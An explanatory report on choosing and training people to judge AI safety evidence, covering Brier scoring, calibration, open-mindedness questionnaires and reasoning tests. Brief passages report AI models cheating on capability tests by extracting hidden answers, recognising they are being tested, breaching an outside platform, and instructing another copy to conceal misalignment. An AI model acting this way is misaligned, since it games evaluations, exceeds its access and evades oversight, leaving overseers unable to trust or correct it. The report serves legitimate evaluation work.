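# Selecting and training people to evaluate AI safety evidence: cognitive traits, tests and calibration training

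## What evaluators judge and how judgement is scored

AI safety evaluation assesses whether an AI system could cause serious harm, whether it tends to, and whether its developer's precautions would stop it. Companies do much of this work on their own models, and governments and independent organisations do some of it too. An evaluator is anyone who decides how far to believe the results, whoever employs them. A test may have measured the wrong thing, an argument for releasing a model may be flawed, and a forecast may come from a person with a poor record. Most of what psychologists know about who judges uncertain claims well comes from outside AI safety, from tournaments in which people assign probabilities to political events and the organisers later check who was right.

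### The evidence

Capability tests measure what a system can do, and even a single number from such a test can depend on a judgement call. In June 2026 METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, published its estimate of the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes in half its attempts. The model cheated often, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate was about 11 hours when it counted the cheating attempts as failures and 71 hours when it excluded them, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. The estimate passed 270 hours when METR counted those attempts as successes, well outside the range in which it trusts its tasks. METR regarded none of these as a robust measurement and used other benchmark scores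 and the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Behavioural tests measure what a system tends to do. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes this from ability, because showing that a system can complete a task is little evidence of when it will attempt it. It also warns that tests may leave out the tools, permissions and incentives that shape behaviour in real use. METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment it was in, and good behaviour is weaker evidence when a model may suspect it is being tested.

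A safety argument uses many pieces of evidence to support one conclusion. Engineers in industries such as aviation and nuclear power write "safety cases", which OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes as comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk. OpenAI calls them an aspiration for AI. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* already partly takes this form. It contains a chain of numbered claims, one of which is that unknown severe and pervasive misalignment (roughly, a model with harmful aims that nobody has noticed) is "very unlikely".

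Judging such an argument is a different skill from guessing whether its conclusion is true. METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February report that rated the risk of catastrophe from AI automating research and development as very low. The reviewers agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence inadequate to establish it. The staff survey behind it was small, its questions were coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. The reviewers wrote that they would likely have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone.

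Incident reports describe what went wrong in use. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and three outside researchers investigated. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they had six days on site and so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote that these agents' output was often wrong or overconfident, or left out key details. Anyone reading the findings also has to allow for these flaws.

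Forecasts give probabilities for possible future events, such as a model reaching a dangerous level of skill by a given year.

In late 2026, the people who judge this evidence work for the developers, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute, and a few outside organisations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, SecureBio and Accenture. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, whose access is narrower than an employee's.

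### Judgements with an answer, and judgements without one

Some of an evaluator's judgements can be checked against outcomes within months, such as whether a second team that repeats a test will get a similar result, or whether any model will pass a given threshold by December. Evaluators who assign probabilities to such questions will soon learn how good their estimates were.

Parry, Williams and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute collected both kinds of judgement in one survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. They asked 77 people to predict the results of a randomised trial that tested whether language models from mid-2025 helped novices with laboratory tasks involved in rebuilding a virus. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete all three core tasks. The true figure was 5.2%, slightly below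 the 6.6% among novices who had only the internet. The same people also estimated the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028. Their median estimate was 0.3% before they saw the trial's results and 0.2% afterwards. The trial's results show how far off the forecast of task completion was, but no one can check whether the outbreak estimate moved by the right amount.

Forecasts of when AI will reach a threshold can be just as clearly wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute's earlier survey, *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, found that most participants thought AI would not match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model did so within months.

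Other judgements can never be checked against an outcome, or can be checked only when it is too late to help anyone. A model that hid its misalignment well would look just like a model that had none, so years without an incident do little to confirm Anthropic's "very unlikely". Apollo Research has a similar problem at OpenAI, where it is to assess four claims that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in full in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. Discovering a single attempt would refute this claim, but finding none would not prove it, however many weeks passed.

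Skill at checkable questions may not extend to uncheckable ones. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that a forecaster can be well calibrated on short, well-specified questions and badly calibrated on long, fuzzy ones. Parry and colleagues' survey is loosely consistent with this, as the 20% of respondents who had best predicted the trial's results gave a median outbreak risk of 0.18%, not very different from everyone else's.

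### The Brier score

Glenn Brier proposed the usual measure of accuracy in 1950, for weather forecasts. For each possible outcome, take the probability the forecaster gave it and subtract 1 if it happened or 0 if it did not. Square the differences and add them up:

Brier score = (f₁ − o₁)² + (f₂ − o₂)² + …

Here f is the forecast for an outcome and o is the 1 or 0. The score runs from 0 (certain and right) to 2 (certain and wrong), so lower is better. Mellers, Stone and colleagues, in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a 2015 study of forecasters, work through a forecast of 75% on an event that then happens:

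(0.75 − 1)² + (0.25 − 0)² = 0.0625 + 0.0625 = 0.125

If the event had not happened, the same forecast would have scored 1.125. A forecaster who says 50% to every yes-or-no question scores 0.5 each time. Some authors use a version that counts only one of the two outcomes and runs from 0 to 1. This halves every score, so published scores can be compared only if they use the same scale.

Evaluators get their best expected score under this rule only by reporting the probability they believe. Statisticians call such a rule "strictly proper". Suppose an evaluator believes a claim is 75% likely to be true. Reporting 75% gives an expected score of 0.375 (0.125 three times in four and 1.125 one time in four). Exaggerating to 100% or hedging at 50% gives a worse expected score of 0.5.

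Scoring forecasts against outcomes is much less useful for rare disasters. If 2028 passes without a large outbreak, a forecast of 0.3% will score about 0.00002 and a forecast of 3% will score 0.0018, a very small difference for a tenfold disagreement about the risk. Over a century, there would be around three outbreaks if the higher figure were right and probably none if the lower one were, but a hiring decision can't wait that long.

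### Calibration and discrimination

A Brier score reflects both calibration and discrimination. Evaluators are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often things happen, so that about 70% of the claims they call 70% likely turn out true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to things that happen than to things that do not.

Suppose two evaluators, Ida and Omar, judge the same twenty claims, ten of which turn out to be true. Ida gives every claim a 50% chance of being true. Half of them are, so her calibration is perfect, but her estimates don't help her employer decide which claims to believe. Omar gives each of the ten true claims a 90% chance and each of the ten false ones a 70% chance. His estimates separate the true claims from the false ones perfectly, but his calibration is poor because none of the claims he rated at 70% turned out to be true.

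Ida and Omar judge a set of claims, half of which are true. Ida gives every claim a 50% chance of being true, while Omar gives the true claims 90% and the false ones 70%. With the Brier score summed over both outcomes, Ida gets 0.5 on every claim. Omar gets 0.02 on each true claim and 0.98 on each false one, which also averages 0.5. An employer who saw only the average would think them equally good, but Omar's fault is much easier to correct. Anyone who knew his record could treat his 70% as a no. Ida's answers can't be corrected this way because they are the same for true and false claims.

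### Correlation, reliability and validity

Three more ideas from psychological testing come up whenever someone proposes a test for choosing evaluators.

A correlation, written r, is a number from −1 to 1 that shows how closely two measures go together. Height in inches and height in centimetres correlate at 1, but psychological tests correlate far less with accuracy. If r is 0.2 and both sets of scores are roughly bell-shaped, the person with the higher test score will also be the more accurate in about 56 of 100 randomly chosen pairs, compared with 50 by chance. At r = 0.5 the figure is 67. A lower Brier score is better, so a useful test correlates negatively with it, and published tables contain many negative values for this reason. Reversing the sign makes a positive value mean better accuracy, so a correlation of −0.2 with the Brier score becomes 0.2.

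Reliability is how consistently a measure gives the same person the same score, or how well its items agree with one another. Cronbach's alpha measures that agreement on a scale from 0 to 1. Mellers and colleagues gave their forecasters a three-question numeracy test, which had an alpha of 0.11. The questions were too easy, with 93%, 92% and 86% of people answering them correctly, so the few mistakes were mostly noise. The forecasters' accuracy had an alpha of 0.88 across questions, meaning that people who did well on some questions tended to do well on the rest.

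Validity is how well a score predicts or reflects what an employer wants to know, here the quality of an evaluator's work. A typing test can be highly reliable, with the same candidates coming out fastest every time, and have no validity for this job. But an unreliable test cannot be highly valid, because noise limits how well its scores can predict anything. In standard testing theory, the correlation between two measures cannot exceed the square root of the product of their reliabilities. For the numeracy test and forecasting accuracy, that limit is √(0.11 × 0.88), or about 0.31, even if numeracy and accuracy were the same thing.

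A test's validity also depends on what it is used for. A test that predicts Brier scores on political questions has been validated for political questions, so it matters who took the tests and what they were forecasting.

### The two tournaments

The Good Judgment Project, run by the University of Pennsylvania and its partners from 2011 to 2015, was one of five university teams competing to find the most accurate way of forecasting world events. IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, set up the competition and chose the questions. The project's main study of individual differences, by Mellers and colleagues, covers the first two seasons and analyses the 743 forecasters who took part in both and made at least 30 predictions. The 199 questions included whether Bashar al-Assad would still be president of Syria at the end of January 2012. Forecasters could update a forecast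 as often as they liked until the question closed, and saw their Brier scores as they went. They received a few hundred dollars whatever their accuracy. Their average score was 0.30, where spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers would have scored 0.53.

Participants needed a bachelor's degree to enter, and almost two thirds had postgraduate training. On a 12-item test of pattern reasoning they averaged 8.56, against 7.07 for first-year students at the University of Toronto. On the Cognitive Reflection Test, three problems with a tempting wrong answer, they averaged 2.10, about level with students at MIT. When everyone in a sample scores high, scores vary less, so a test's correlation with accuracy is weaker than it would be across the whole population, an effect psychologists call range restriction. This may matter less to an employer than to a researcher, since applicants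 for an evaluator's post will probably be a select group too.

The Hybrid Forecasting Competition, IARPA's follow-up, looked for ways to combine human judgement with statistical models. Most of the findings on individual forecasters come from one research group's data. In 2018, 1,939 volunteers signed up with the group and took the tests, 559 made any forecast, and 326 made at least the five that the analysis required. In 2019, the group paid 547 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, to make at least five forecasts in each session. Only 11% had a bachelor's degree.

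| | Good Judgment Project, main study | Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 2018 | Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters analysed | 743 | 326 | 547 |
| Recruits | Graduates with a small flat payment | Unpaid volunteers | Paid online workers |
| Questions | 199 | 188 | 398 |
| Average time a question stayed open | 109 days | 68 days | 87 days |
| Questions answered per person, on average | 121 | 14 | 55 |

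The 2019 season is a useful check on the others, because a finding that holds for both keen graduates and paid workers with little education beyond school is less likely to depend on who signed up.

These tournaments are a fairly good match for an evaluator's checkable judgements. "Will a model pass this test by March?" is the same sort of question as the one about Assad. The rest of the job is more like that of the working intelligence analysts whom Mellers and colleagues contrast with their own forecasters. Analysts often make vague verbal forecasts that nobody can score, so they get little feedback. They are also under pressure not to repeat their last mistake, so they raise the alarm more readily after being blamed for a missed attack and less readily after being blamed for a false alarm. An evaluator who writes "somewhat unlikely" in a risk report, and who knows that a missed danger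 would do far more harm than a needless delay, is in much the same position. The Brier score penalises both errors equally, so it does not reflect this difference in harm.

Tournament forecasters could also skip any question, and in 2018 they skipped most of them. They worked largely from news and other public sources, and their forecasts did not affect the events. Evaluators read technical evidence, some of it confidential, about systems that can respond to being tested. Before METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI told it about incidents that included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment.

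## Questionnaires for open-mindedness and need for cognition

Forecasters in both tournaments filled in questionnaires about how they think. An employer could give candidates similar questionnaires, which take a few minutes and provide a score before the candidates have made any forecasts. The two questionnaires with the most evidence behind them measure actively open-minded thinking (AOT), the disposition to look for evidence against one's own view and weigh it fairly, and need for cognition, the tendency to seek out and enjoy effortful thinking.

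### What the scales contain

The psychologist Jonathan Baron developed the idea of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) in the 1980s and 1990s as a standard of good thinking for any field. He argued that good thinkers look for reasons why they might be wrong and avoid overconfidence in the conclusions they favour. In 1997, Keith Stanovich and Richard West turned the idea into a questionnaire in which people rate how much they agree with general statements about reasoning. Agreeing that "people should revise their beliefs in response to new information or evidence" raises the score, and agreeing that "changing your mind is a sign of weakness" lowers it.

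By 2007 the questionnaire had 41 items, and researchers wanted something shorter. Haran, Ritov and Mellers (2013), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking in information acquisition, accuracy, and calibration*, used seven items that Baron had picked as closest to his idea and most suitable for non-students. Answers run from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Four of the items describe closed-minded thinking, so the scorer subtracts those answers from 8. For example, someone who completely agrees that changing your mind is a sign of weakness gets 1 point for that item.

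*Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement* (Stanovich and Toplak, 2023) recommends a 13-item version. It keeps all seven of those items, slightly reworded, and adds six more about topics such as deciding quickly and being comfortable with an idea that feels right whether or not it is true. Answers run from 1 to 6 with no neutral point, and eight items are reverse-scored. Stanovich and Toplak also replaced the word "belief" with words like "opinion" and "conclusion" after finding that "belief" made religious people score lower.

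The longer version is more reliable. Stanovich and Toplak calculated a Cronbach's alpha of 0.84 from the 12 of its items that were already in an earlier questionnaire of theirs. *Actively Open-Minded Thinking*, by Svedholm-Häkkinen and Lindeman, reports alphas between 0.47 and 0.66 for the shorter version's seven items in four Finnish samples. In the largest sample, of 2,735 people, scores on the seven items correlated at only 0.60 with scores on all 41. Part of the difference between the two sets of scores may not matter to an employer, because the seven items are mostly about evidence, while the 41 also cover attitudes to people, such as tolerance of other people's lifestyles.

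John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced need for cognition in 1982. They found that low scorers enjoyed simple tasks more, while high scorers enjoyed difficult ones more. The usual version has 18 statements, such as "I prefer complex to simple problems" and "Thinking is not my idea of fun", and half of them are reverse-scored. Need for cognition and AOT overlap, with a correlation of 0.36 in one of Haran and colleagues' samples, but they differ because a person can love thinking hard and spend all that effort defending what they already believe.

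*Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (Atanasov and Himmelstein, 2023) lists two other measures of thinking style that forecasting researchers have used, alongside AOT and need for cognition. Need for closure is the wish for a firm answer and a dislike of ambiguity, so people who score high on it should tend to be worse forecasters. The fox-hedgehog measure comes from *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock's 2005 book on political experts. Hedgehogs see the world through one big idea, while foxes draw on many perspectives. Researchers can measure this with several statements or with a single item that asks people which animal they resemble. Job applicants who have read Tetlock would know that an employer prefers foxes.

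### Three experiments on gathering information

Haran and colleagues ran three online experiments to test whether thinking styles predict accuracy, and why. They recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, which later supplied the forecasters for the 2019 Hybrid Forecasting season. Participants filled in questionnaires on actively open-minded thinking (AOT), need for cognition, grit (perseverance towards long-term goals) and maximising (holding out for the best option instead of settling for one that is good enough).

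In one experiment, 183 people looked for four seconds at a screen of scattered objects, such as 47 balls in four colours, and could look again as often as they liked. They then said which type of object was most common and how sure they were, and gave a range that they were 80% confident contained the total number. On average they looked 5.7 times, chose the right type 72% of the time and were 69% confident, so they were well calibrated on this question. Their ranges were far too narrow and contained the true number only 52% of the time.

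People who looked more often were more accurate, with correlations of 0.42 for choosing the right type and 0.31 for the ranges. AOT was the only thinking style that predicted both how often people looked and how accurate they were. Need for cognition did not significantly predict either. AOT's links with accuracy were equivalent to correlations of about 0.18 for choosing the right type and 0.28 for the ranges. When Haran and colleagues controlled for how often people looked, the first link disappeared and the second shrank. Open-minded people seemed to be more accurate largely because they had gathered more information.

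To test this explanation, the researchers showed the same kind of screens to 220 new participants, but fixed the number of looks at two, five or eight instead of letting them choose. People who got five looks chose the right type more often than people who got two (72% against 61%), and eight looks were no better than five. AOT no longer predicted accuracy, and neither did any other trait they measured. This was a narrow test of open-mindedness, though, because participants had no prior opinion about the balls on a screen to give up.

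In the last experiment, Haran and colleagues asked 200 people to predict the winners of ten American football games from 2003, without telling them the season. Before each prediction, participants could ask for up to ten facts, such as a team's record or its injuries. They asked for about two on average. Their average confidence was 71%, but only 57% of their predictions were correct.

In six of the games, the team with the better record won. On these games, AOT again predicted how many facts people gathered and how accurate they were, this time with a correlation of about 0.21, and high scorers were less overconfident. The other four games were upsets, and on these the people who had gathered more facts did much worse (r = −0.50). High AOT scorers also did slightly worse on the upsets, but the difference was not statistically significant. Haran and colleagues could sort the games this way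 only because they knew the results. Someone predicting all ten doesn't know which will be upsets, so the experiment supports only the claim that searching for more evidence improves predictions when the available evidence points the right way.

An evaluator can't assume that gathering more evidence leads to a more accurate conclusion. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, running more tests of the same kind only adds support for the wrong conclusion. The experiment with fixed looks is also relevant to outside reviewers, because a reviewer who receives a fixed set of documents has less chance to benefit from being inquisitive than one who can ask the developer for more.

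### Results from the tournaments

Forecasting tournaments are closer to an evaluator's job than a perception task that takes a few minutes. Mellers and colleagues measured AOT in the Good Judgment Project. Himmelstein, Atanasov and Budescu (2021), in *Forecasting forecaster accuracy*, measured it with an eight-item scale in both seasons of the Hybrid Forecasting Competition. They measured need for cognition only in 2018, before they cut their test items from 106 to 36. In the table, a positive correlation means that people with higher scores made more accurate forecasts.

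| | Good Judgment Project | Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 2018 | Hybrid Forecasting Competition, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOT: correlation with accuracy | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.00 |
| AOT: reliability (alpha) | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.24 |
| Need for cognition: correlation with accuracy | not measured | 0.15 | not measured |
| Need for cognition: reliability (alpha) | not measured | 0.85 | not measured |

These correlations are weak. At 0.10, the person with the higher AOT score will be the better forecaster in about 53 of 100 random pairs, and at 0.15 in about 55. Unreliable measurement explains only a small part of the weakness, since the correlation in the Good Judgment Project would have been about 0.13 even with perfectly reliable measures of AOT and accuracy. Schuler and colleagues also reported in 2025 that the links between thinking styles and accuracy were very small.

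Need for cognition predicted accuracy about as well as AOT in 2018, although it had predicted nothing in Haran and colleagues' experiments. The difference may lie in the task. Looking at balls on a screen takes seconds, but the 2018 volunteers forecast for months without pay, and those who made more forecasts tended to be more accurate later. People who enjoy thinking may have kept going for longer. With 326 forecasters, however, a correlation of 0.15 is consistent with a true value anywhere between 0.04 and 0.25, so one season is weak evidence.

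The AOT scale was unreliable in 2019, when the forecasters were paid online workers. Its alpha was 0.24, which means that people who gave an open-minded answer to one item were hardly more likely than others to give one to the next. Careless answering can cause this. Suppose a worker who wants to finish quickly clicks 6 ("agree") for every statement on the seven-item scale. The three open-minded statements earn 6 points each and the four closed-minded ones earn 2 points each, so the worker looks very open-minded on some items and very closed-minded on others. If enough people do this, answers are no longer consistent across items and the total score means little.

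Paid workers don't always produce this result. Haran and colleagues also recruited Mechanical Turk workers, for 50 cents each, and the workers' AOT scores did predict accuracy. The 2019 forecasters gave reasonably consistent answers on a test of number sequences (alpha = 0.77). Solving a number sequence takes some effort, whereas people can give any answer to an agree-or-disagree question.

Low reliability probably doesn't explain all of the fall in AOT's correlation with accuracy from 0.15 to 0.00. If AOT had been as relevant in 2019 as in 2018, the drop in alpha from 0.64 to 0.24 would have cut the correlation only to about 0.09. With some 500 forecasters, a result of 0.00 would then be unlikely but not extraordinary. Himmelstein and colleagues suggest that a longer questionnaire might have worked better. AOT may also matter less among people who forecast for the money.

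### Judging arguments and avoiding errors

The better case for measuring actively open-minded thinking (AOT) is that evaluators have to judge an argument separately from its conclusion, as METR did with Anthropic's risk report. Forecasting tournaments don't score this part of the job.

Marin, Lindeman and Svedholm-Häkkinen (2024), in *Susceptibility to poor arguments*, tested something close to this skill. They asked 1,325 Finns to rate, from 1 to 5, how well justified 50 bad arguments were. The arguments were about cannabis, euthanasia, genetically modified food, immigration and nuclear power. One was that the world should not build more nuclear power because splitting atoms is unnatural. People who scored higher on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) gave the bad arguments lower ratings (r = −0.38). This link remained after controlling for age, familiarity with argumentation, need for cognition,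 trust in intuition, cognitive reflection and scientific reasoning. Only scientific reasoning was as strong a predictor. Need for cognition added nothing significant overall. It predicted lower ratings for bad arguments that people disagreed with, but not for bad arguments on their own side.

Marin and colleagues calculated their scores from the bad arguments alone and used the 20 good ones as filler. A participant who thought every argument was poor would therefore have looked like an excellent judge. An employer who copied the test would need to score the good arguments too.

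Psychologists study reasoning errors with problems that have a tempting wrong answer. One asks whether a woman with a history of political activism is more likely to be a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Many people choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. Stanovich and Toplak report that their 30-item scale of actively open-minded thinking (AOT) correlated with all 20 parts of a test made up largely of such problems. In 17 of the 20, AOT still predicted performance after they allowed for cognitive ability. Higher AOT scores also go with less superstition, at correlations between −0.38 and −0.59 for the later versions of the scale, and somewhat more weakly with less belief in conspiracy theories. The superstition correlations are weaker evidence than their size suggests, because they compare one questionnaire with another.

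### Objections

The most serious problem is that AOT does not predict myside bias, the tendency to look for and interpret evidence in ways that favour what one wants to be true. Avoiding this bias is central to Baron's idea. Stanovich and Toplak, who have worked on the scale for decades, reviewed studies from their own laboratory and others and found no sign that high scorers are less prone to it. In one study, liberals and conservatives with high AOT scores disagreed more about climate change than those with low scores, but another study did not find this.

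In Marin and colleagues' data, people who scored high on actively open-minded thinking (AOT) were better at rejecting bad arguments for their own side and for the other side. The improvement was almost the same for both, so high scorers were hardly any fairer. On average, participants rated a bad argument 0.65 points higher when it supported their own view. By a rough calculation from the published figures, this gap would be only about 0.03 points smaller for someone with an AOT score one standard deviation above average.

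Stanovich and Toplak's explanation is that AOT helps people let go of a tempting answer but not a conviction. Convictions are usually about things that facts alone can't settle, such as whether a country spends too much on health care. They also point out that someone who is biased on one topic is not especially likely to be biased on another. Whether an AI model passed a test is a matter of fact, but many applicants for an evaluator's job would have convictions about whether companies are developing AI too quickly. A general questionnaire will not show which of them would let those convictions affect how they read a test result.

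The questionnaires also depend on people describing themselves accurately, and almost everyone likes to think of themselves as open-minded. Marin and colleagues' participants averaged 4.23 out of 5 on AOT, with a standard deviation of 0.43, so most of them scored in the top part of the scale. They had nothing to gain from a high score, but applicants do have something to gain and can easily guess the approved answers, so faking is a concern for any employer who uses the scale.

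AOT scores correlate with religion and politics, partly because of how psychologists worded the items. Some studies with short versions of the scale found correlations of −0.58 to −0.70 between AOT and measures of religiosity. Stanovich and Toplak had usually found −0.25 to −0.40 with longer versions, and traced the difference to items about revising one's "beliefs". They suggest that secular people take the word to mean something easy to change, such as a preference for one brand of cola, while religious people think of God. When other researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation with religious belief fell from −0.42 to −0.20. Stanovich and Toplak admit that they were slow to notice the problem because everyone who wrote the items was secular. An employer who uses an older version could screen out religious applicants because of how they understood this word.

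The items also work better in some countries than in others. Segrè Cohen, Bearth and Drummond Otten (2025), in *The role of actively open-minded thinking*, gave an 11-item version of the scale to 613 Americans and 589 German-speaking Swiss. Its alpha was 0.70 in the United States and 0.62 in Switzerland, compared with 0.86 in earlier research. In both countries, people who agreed that experts are willing to admit uncertainty scored slightly lower on the rest of the scale, when they should have scored higher. Americans agreed much more than the Swiss that there is nothing wrong with being undecided about many issues, and in Switzerland answers to this item were almost unrelated to answers to the others. Average scores were close, at 3.8 and 3.7 out of 5, but for an organisation that hires internationally, a pass mark chosen in one country could mean something different in another.

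### The Ideological Turing Test

Stanovich and Toplak conclude that to learn how people treat evidence on a contested issue, researchers have to show them evidence against something they actually believe and observe how they respond. In *The Ideological Turing Test*, Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025) criticise the AOT scales, quoting an analysis by Janssen and colleagues which found that no set of the 41 items could validly rank people by open-mindedness. They instead use a different behavioural measure, which tests whether people can state their opponents' case so well that the opponents agree with it. The economist Bryan Caplan proposed the idea in 2011 and named it after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a human.

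Brand and colleagues recruited 600 people in the UK, 100 from each side of the debates over veganism, Covid-19 vaccines and Brexit. Each person wrote three reasons that someone on their own side might give and three that an opponent might give. Another 1,200 people then rated how strongly they agreed with the reasons, without knowing which side the writers were on. Ten people from each side rated each reason.

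The researchers judged the reasons by two standards. Under the absolute standard, a reason passed if people who really held the view agreed or strongly agreed with it. Under the relative standard, it passed if they rated it at least as highly as the average reason from their own side. By the absolute standard, 71% of the reasons that non-vegans wrote on behalf of vegans passed, but only 32% of those that vegans wrote on behalf of non-vegans did. By the relative standard, 71% of each group's reasons passed. Vegans tended to agree with any argument for veganism, while non-vegans were lukewarm even about arguments for their own position. Pass rates under the relative standard were about 65% for Brexit and 54% for vaccines.

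People who passed viewed their opponents more favorably, although in most comparisons the difference was small. On Brexit, 38% of those who failed rejected the idea that the other side was ignorant, compared with 41% of those who passed. On veganism, 44% of those who failed the absolute standard rejected the idea that their opponents were immoral, compared with 70% of those who passed it. Under the relative standard, the figures were 56% and 58%. People who said they spent more time reading about a topic, or discussing it with people who disagreed, were no more likely to pass. Vegans and non-vegans who did more of either were less likely to meet the absolute standard.

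The test is harder to fake than a questionnaire, because candidates have to show that they understand a view, not just say that they respect it. But it measures only part of what an evaluator needs. Brand and colleagues asked for reasons that opponents would recognise, which need not be good reasons, and a person can describe an argument accurately without giving it any weight. They also removed sarcastic remarks before anyone rated the reasons, which probably helped some writers to pass. They did not compare the results with AOT scores or with accuracy on any forecasting task.

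An employer could adapt the test by asking candidates who think a catastrophe from AI is unlikely to write the reasons a worried researcher would give, and asking worried candidates to do the opposite. People who hold each view would then rate the answers. The employer would also need ratings of reasons written by people who really hold the view, because the veganism results show that a candidate could otherwise fail just because people on the other side rarely agree strongly with anything.

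## Reasoning tests and the Forecasting Proficiency Test

Reasoning tests have right answers, so candidates can't raise their scores by guessing which attitudes an employer wants. Someone who clicks through at random gets a low score instead of a misleading one. These tests also predict forecasting accuracy better than questionnaires about thinking style do. The advantage was modest in the tournaments and is very large in newer studies by the Forecasting Research Institute, although much of the increase may come from differences in who took part and what they forecast.

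### The tasks

Seven kinds of task come up repeatedly in research on forecasters. The items below are invented, but each follows the format of a real test.

| Task | Invented item | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix reasoning | A 3×3 grid has circles in the top row, squares in the middle row and triangles in the bottom row. From left to right, the shapes contain one, two and three dots. The bottom-right cell is empty. What belongs there? | A triangle with three dots |
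| Number series | 3, 4, 6, 9, 13, … What comes next? | 18 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | The number of pupils who have heard a rumour doubles every day. The whole school has heard it after 10 days. After how many days had half the school heard it? | 9 |
| Berlin Numeracy Test | A village has 1,000 people, and 400 of them own a dog. Of the dog owners, 100 cycle to work. Of the others, 300 do. What is the chance that a villager who cycles to work owns a dog? | 25% |
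| Bayesian updating | One bag holds 70 red balls and 30 blue ones, and another holds 30 red and 70 blue. You pick a bag at random and draw four balls, putting each one back. Three are red and one is blue. How likely is it that you picked the mostly red bag? | 84% |
| Denominator neglect | You win a prize for drawing a red ball. Would you rather draw from a bowl with 1 red ball among 10, or from one with 8 red balls among 100? | The first (10% against 8%) |
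| Probabilistic coherence | You think a bridge has a 30% chance of opening by June. Could you also think it has a 20% chance of opening by December? | No |

Matrices and number series measure how well people can find a rule and extend it. Psychologists often use matrices to estimate general intelligence because solving them takes no words or background knowledge. In the Cognitive Reflection item, the tempting wrong answer is 5 days. In the denominator task, the mistake is to focus on the eight red balls and ignore the other 92.

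The Bayesian task is the closest to an evaluator's daily work. An evaluator solves the same kind of problem whenever a model gets a result that a safe model would usually get but an unsafe one would sometimes get too. The task states how many red balls are in each bag, but nobody can tell an evaluator how often safe and unsafe models would get the result.

### Correlations with accuracy

Mellers and colleagues gave several of these tests to the 743 forecasters in the main Good Judgment Project study, along with two true-or-false quizzes on current affairs. The last column below shows the estimated correlation if the researchers had measured both the trait and forecasting accuracy without error. Positive values again mean that higher scores went with better accuracy.

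| Measure | Reliability (alpha) | Correlation with accuracy | Estimate without measurement error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix reasoning | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.29 |
| Cognitive Reflection Test | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Four further reflection items | 0.70 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Numeracy | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Political knowledge, year 1 | 0.53 | 0.18 | 0.26 |
| Political knowledge, year 2 | 0.64 | 0.20 | 0.27 |
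| Actively open-minded thinking | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Need for closure | 0.55 | −0.03 | −0.04 |

Matrix reasoning was the best single predictor (r = 0.23). With a correlation of this size, the person with the higher score will be the better forecaster in about 57 of 100 random pairs, compared with 53 for AOT. Combining the reasoning tests into one score did not predict better (r = 0.22). The estimate of 0.29 for numeracy is very uncertain because the test was unreliable, but it suggests that the problem was three easy questions and that numeracy itself may matter.

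Reasoning tests kept their advantage over questionnaires when Mellers and colleagues analyzed all the traits together, along with training and teamwork. Reasoning ability and political knowledge still predicted accuracy, but AOT was no longer a statistically significant predictor. Himmelstein and colleagues also found that intelligence predicted accuracy in both Hybrid Forecasting seasons, including the one in which AOT did not predict it.

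This is partly because a test measures the skill directly, whereas a questionnaire relies on people's opinions of their own habits. Forecasters who can extend a number series can use the same skill to forecast an oil price. Stronger reasoners also revised their forecasts more often, which accounted for part of their advantage.

The knowledge quizzes predicted accuracy nearly as well as the matrix reasoning tests did, and scores on the two were almost unrelated (r = 0.05 and 0.08). An employer would therefore learn more from using both kinds of test than from a longer reasoning test. For evaluators, the equivalent of political knowledge would be knowledge of how AI systems are trained and tested, but no one has measured how well this predicts the quality of their judgements.

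### Practice and the fading link

Matrix scores correlated at 0.22 with accuracy on the tournament's first 50 questions and at only 0.10 on the last 50. Mellers and colleagues found similar results for the first and last 30 or 40 questions. They interpret the drop as a sign that practice narrows the gap between forecasters, at least among people who are already above average. Regular feedback over two seasons gave slower starters many chances to catch up.

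Another possible explanation is that conditions changed. The early and late questions came from different seasons, and between the two the researchers moved some forecasters into teams and trained others. Working in a team correlated with accuracy at 0.30, more than any reasoning test did, so these changes could have hidden differences in ability. The late questions may also have measured accuracy less precisely. Lower precision is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because accuracy on the last 50 questions would have had to be only about a fifth as reliable as on the first 50.

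If practice closes the gap, a reasoning test mostly helps an employer identify people who will start well, and it becomes less useful as they gain experience. But evaluators rarely get the steady feedback that tournament forecasters had, so a gap between evaluators might last longer. If the reshuffle explains the drop, the drop is not evidence about the effect of practice. In either case, a candidate's past forecasting accuracy is a better guide than a matrix test once they have enough scored forecasts.

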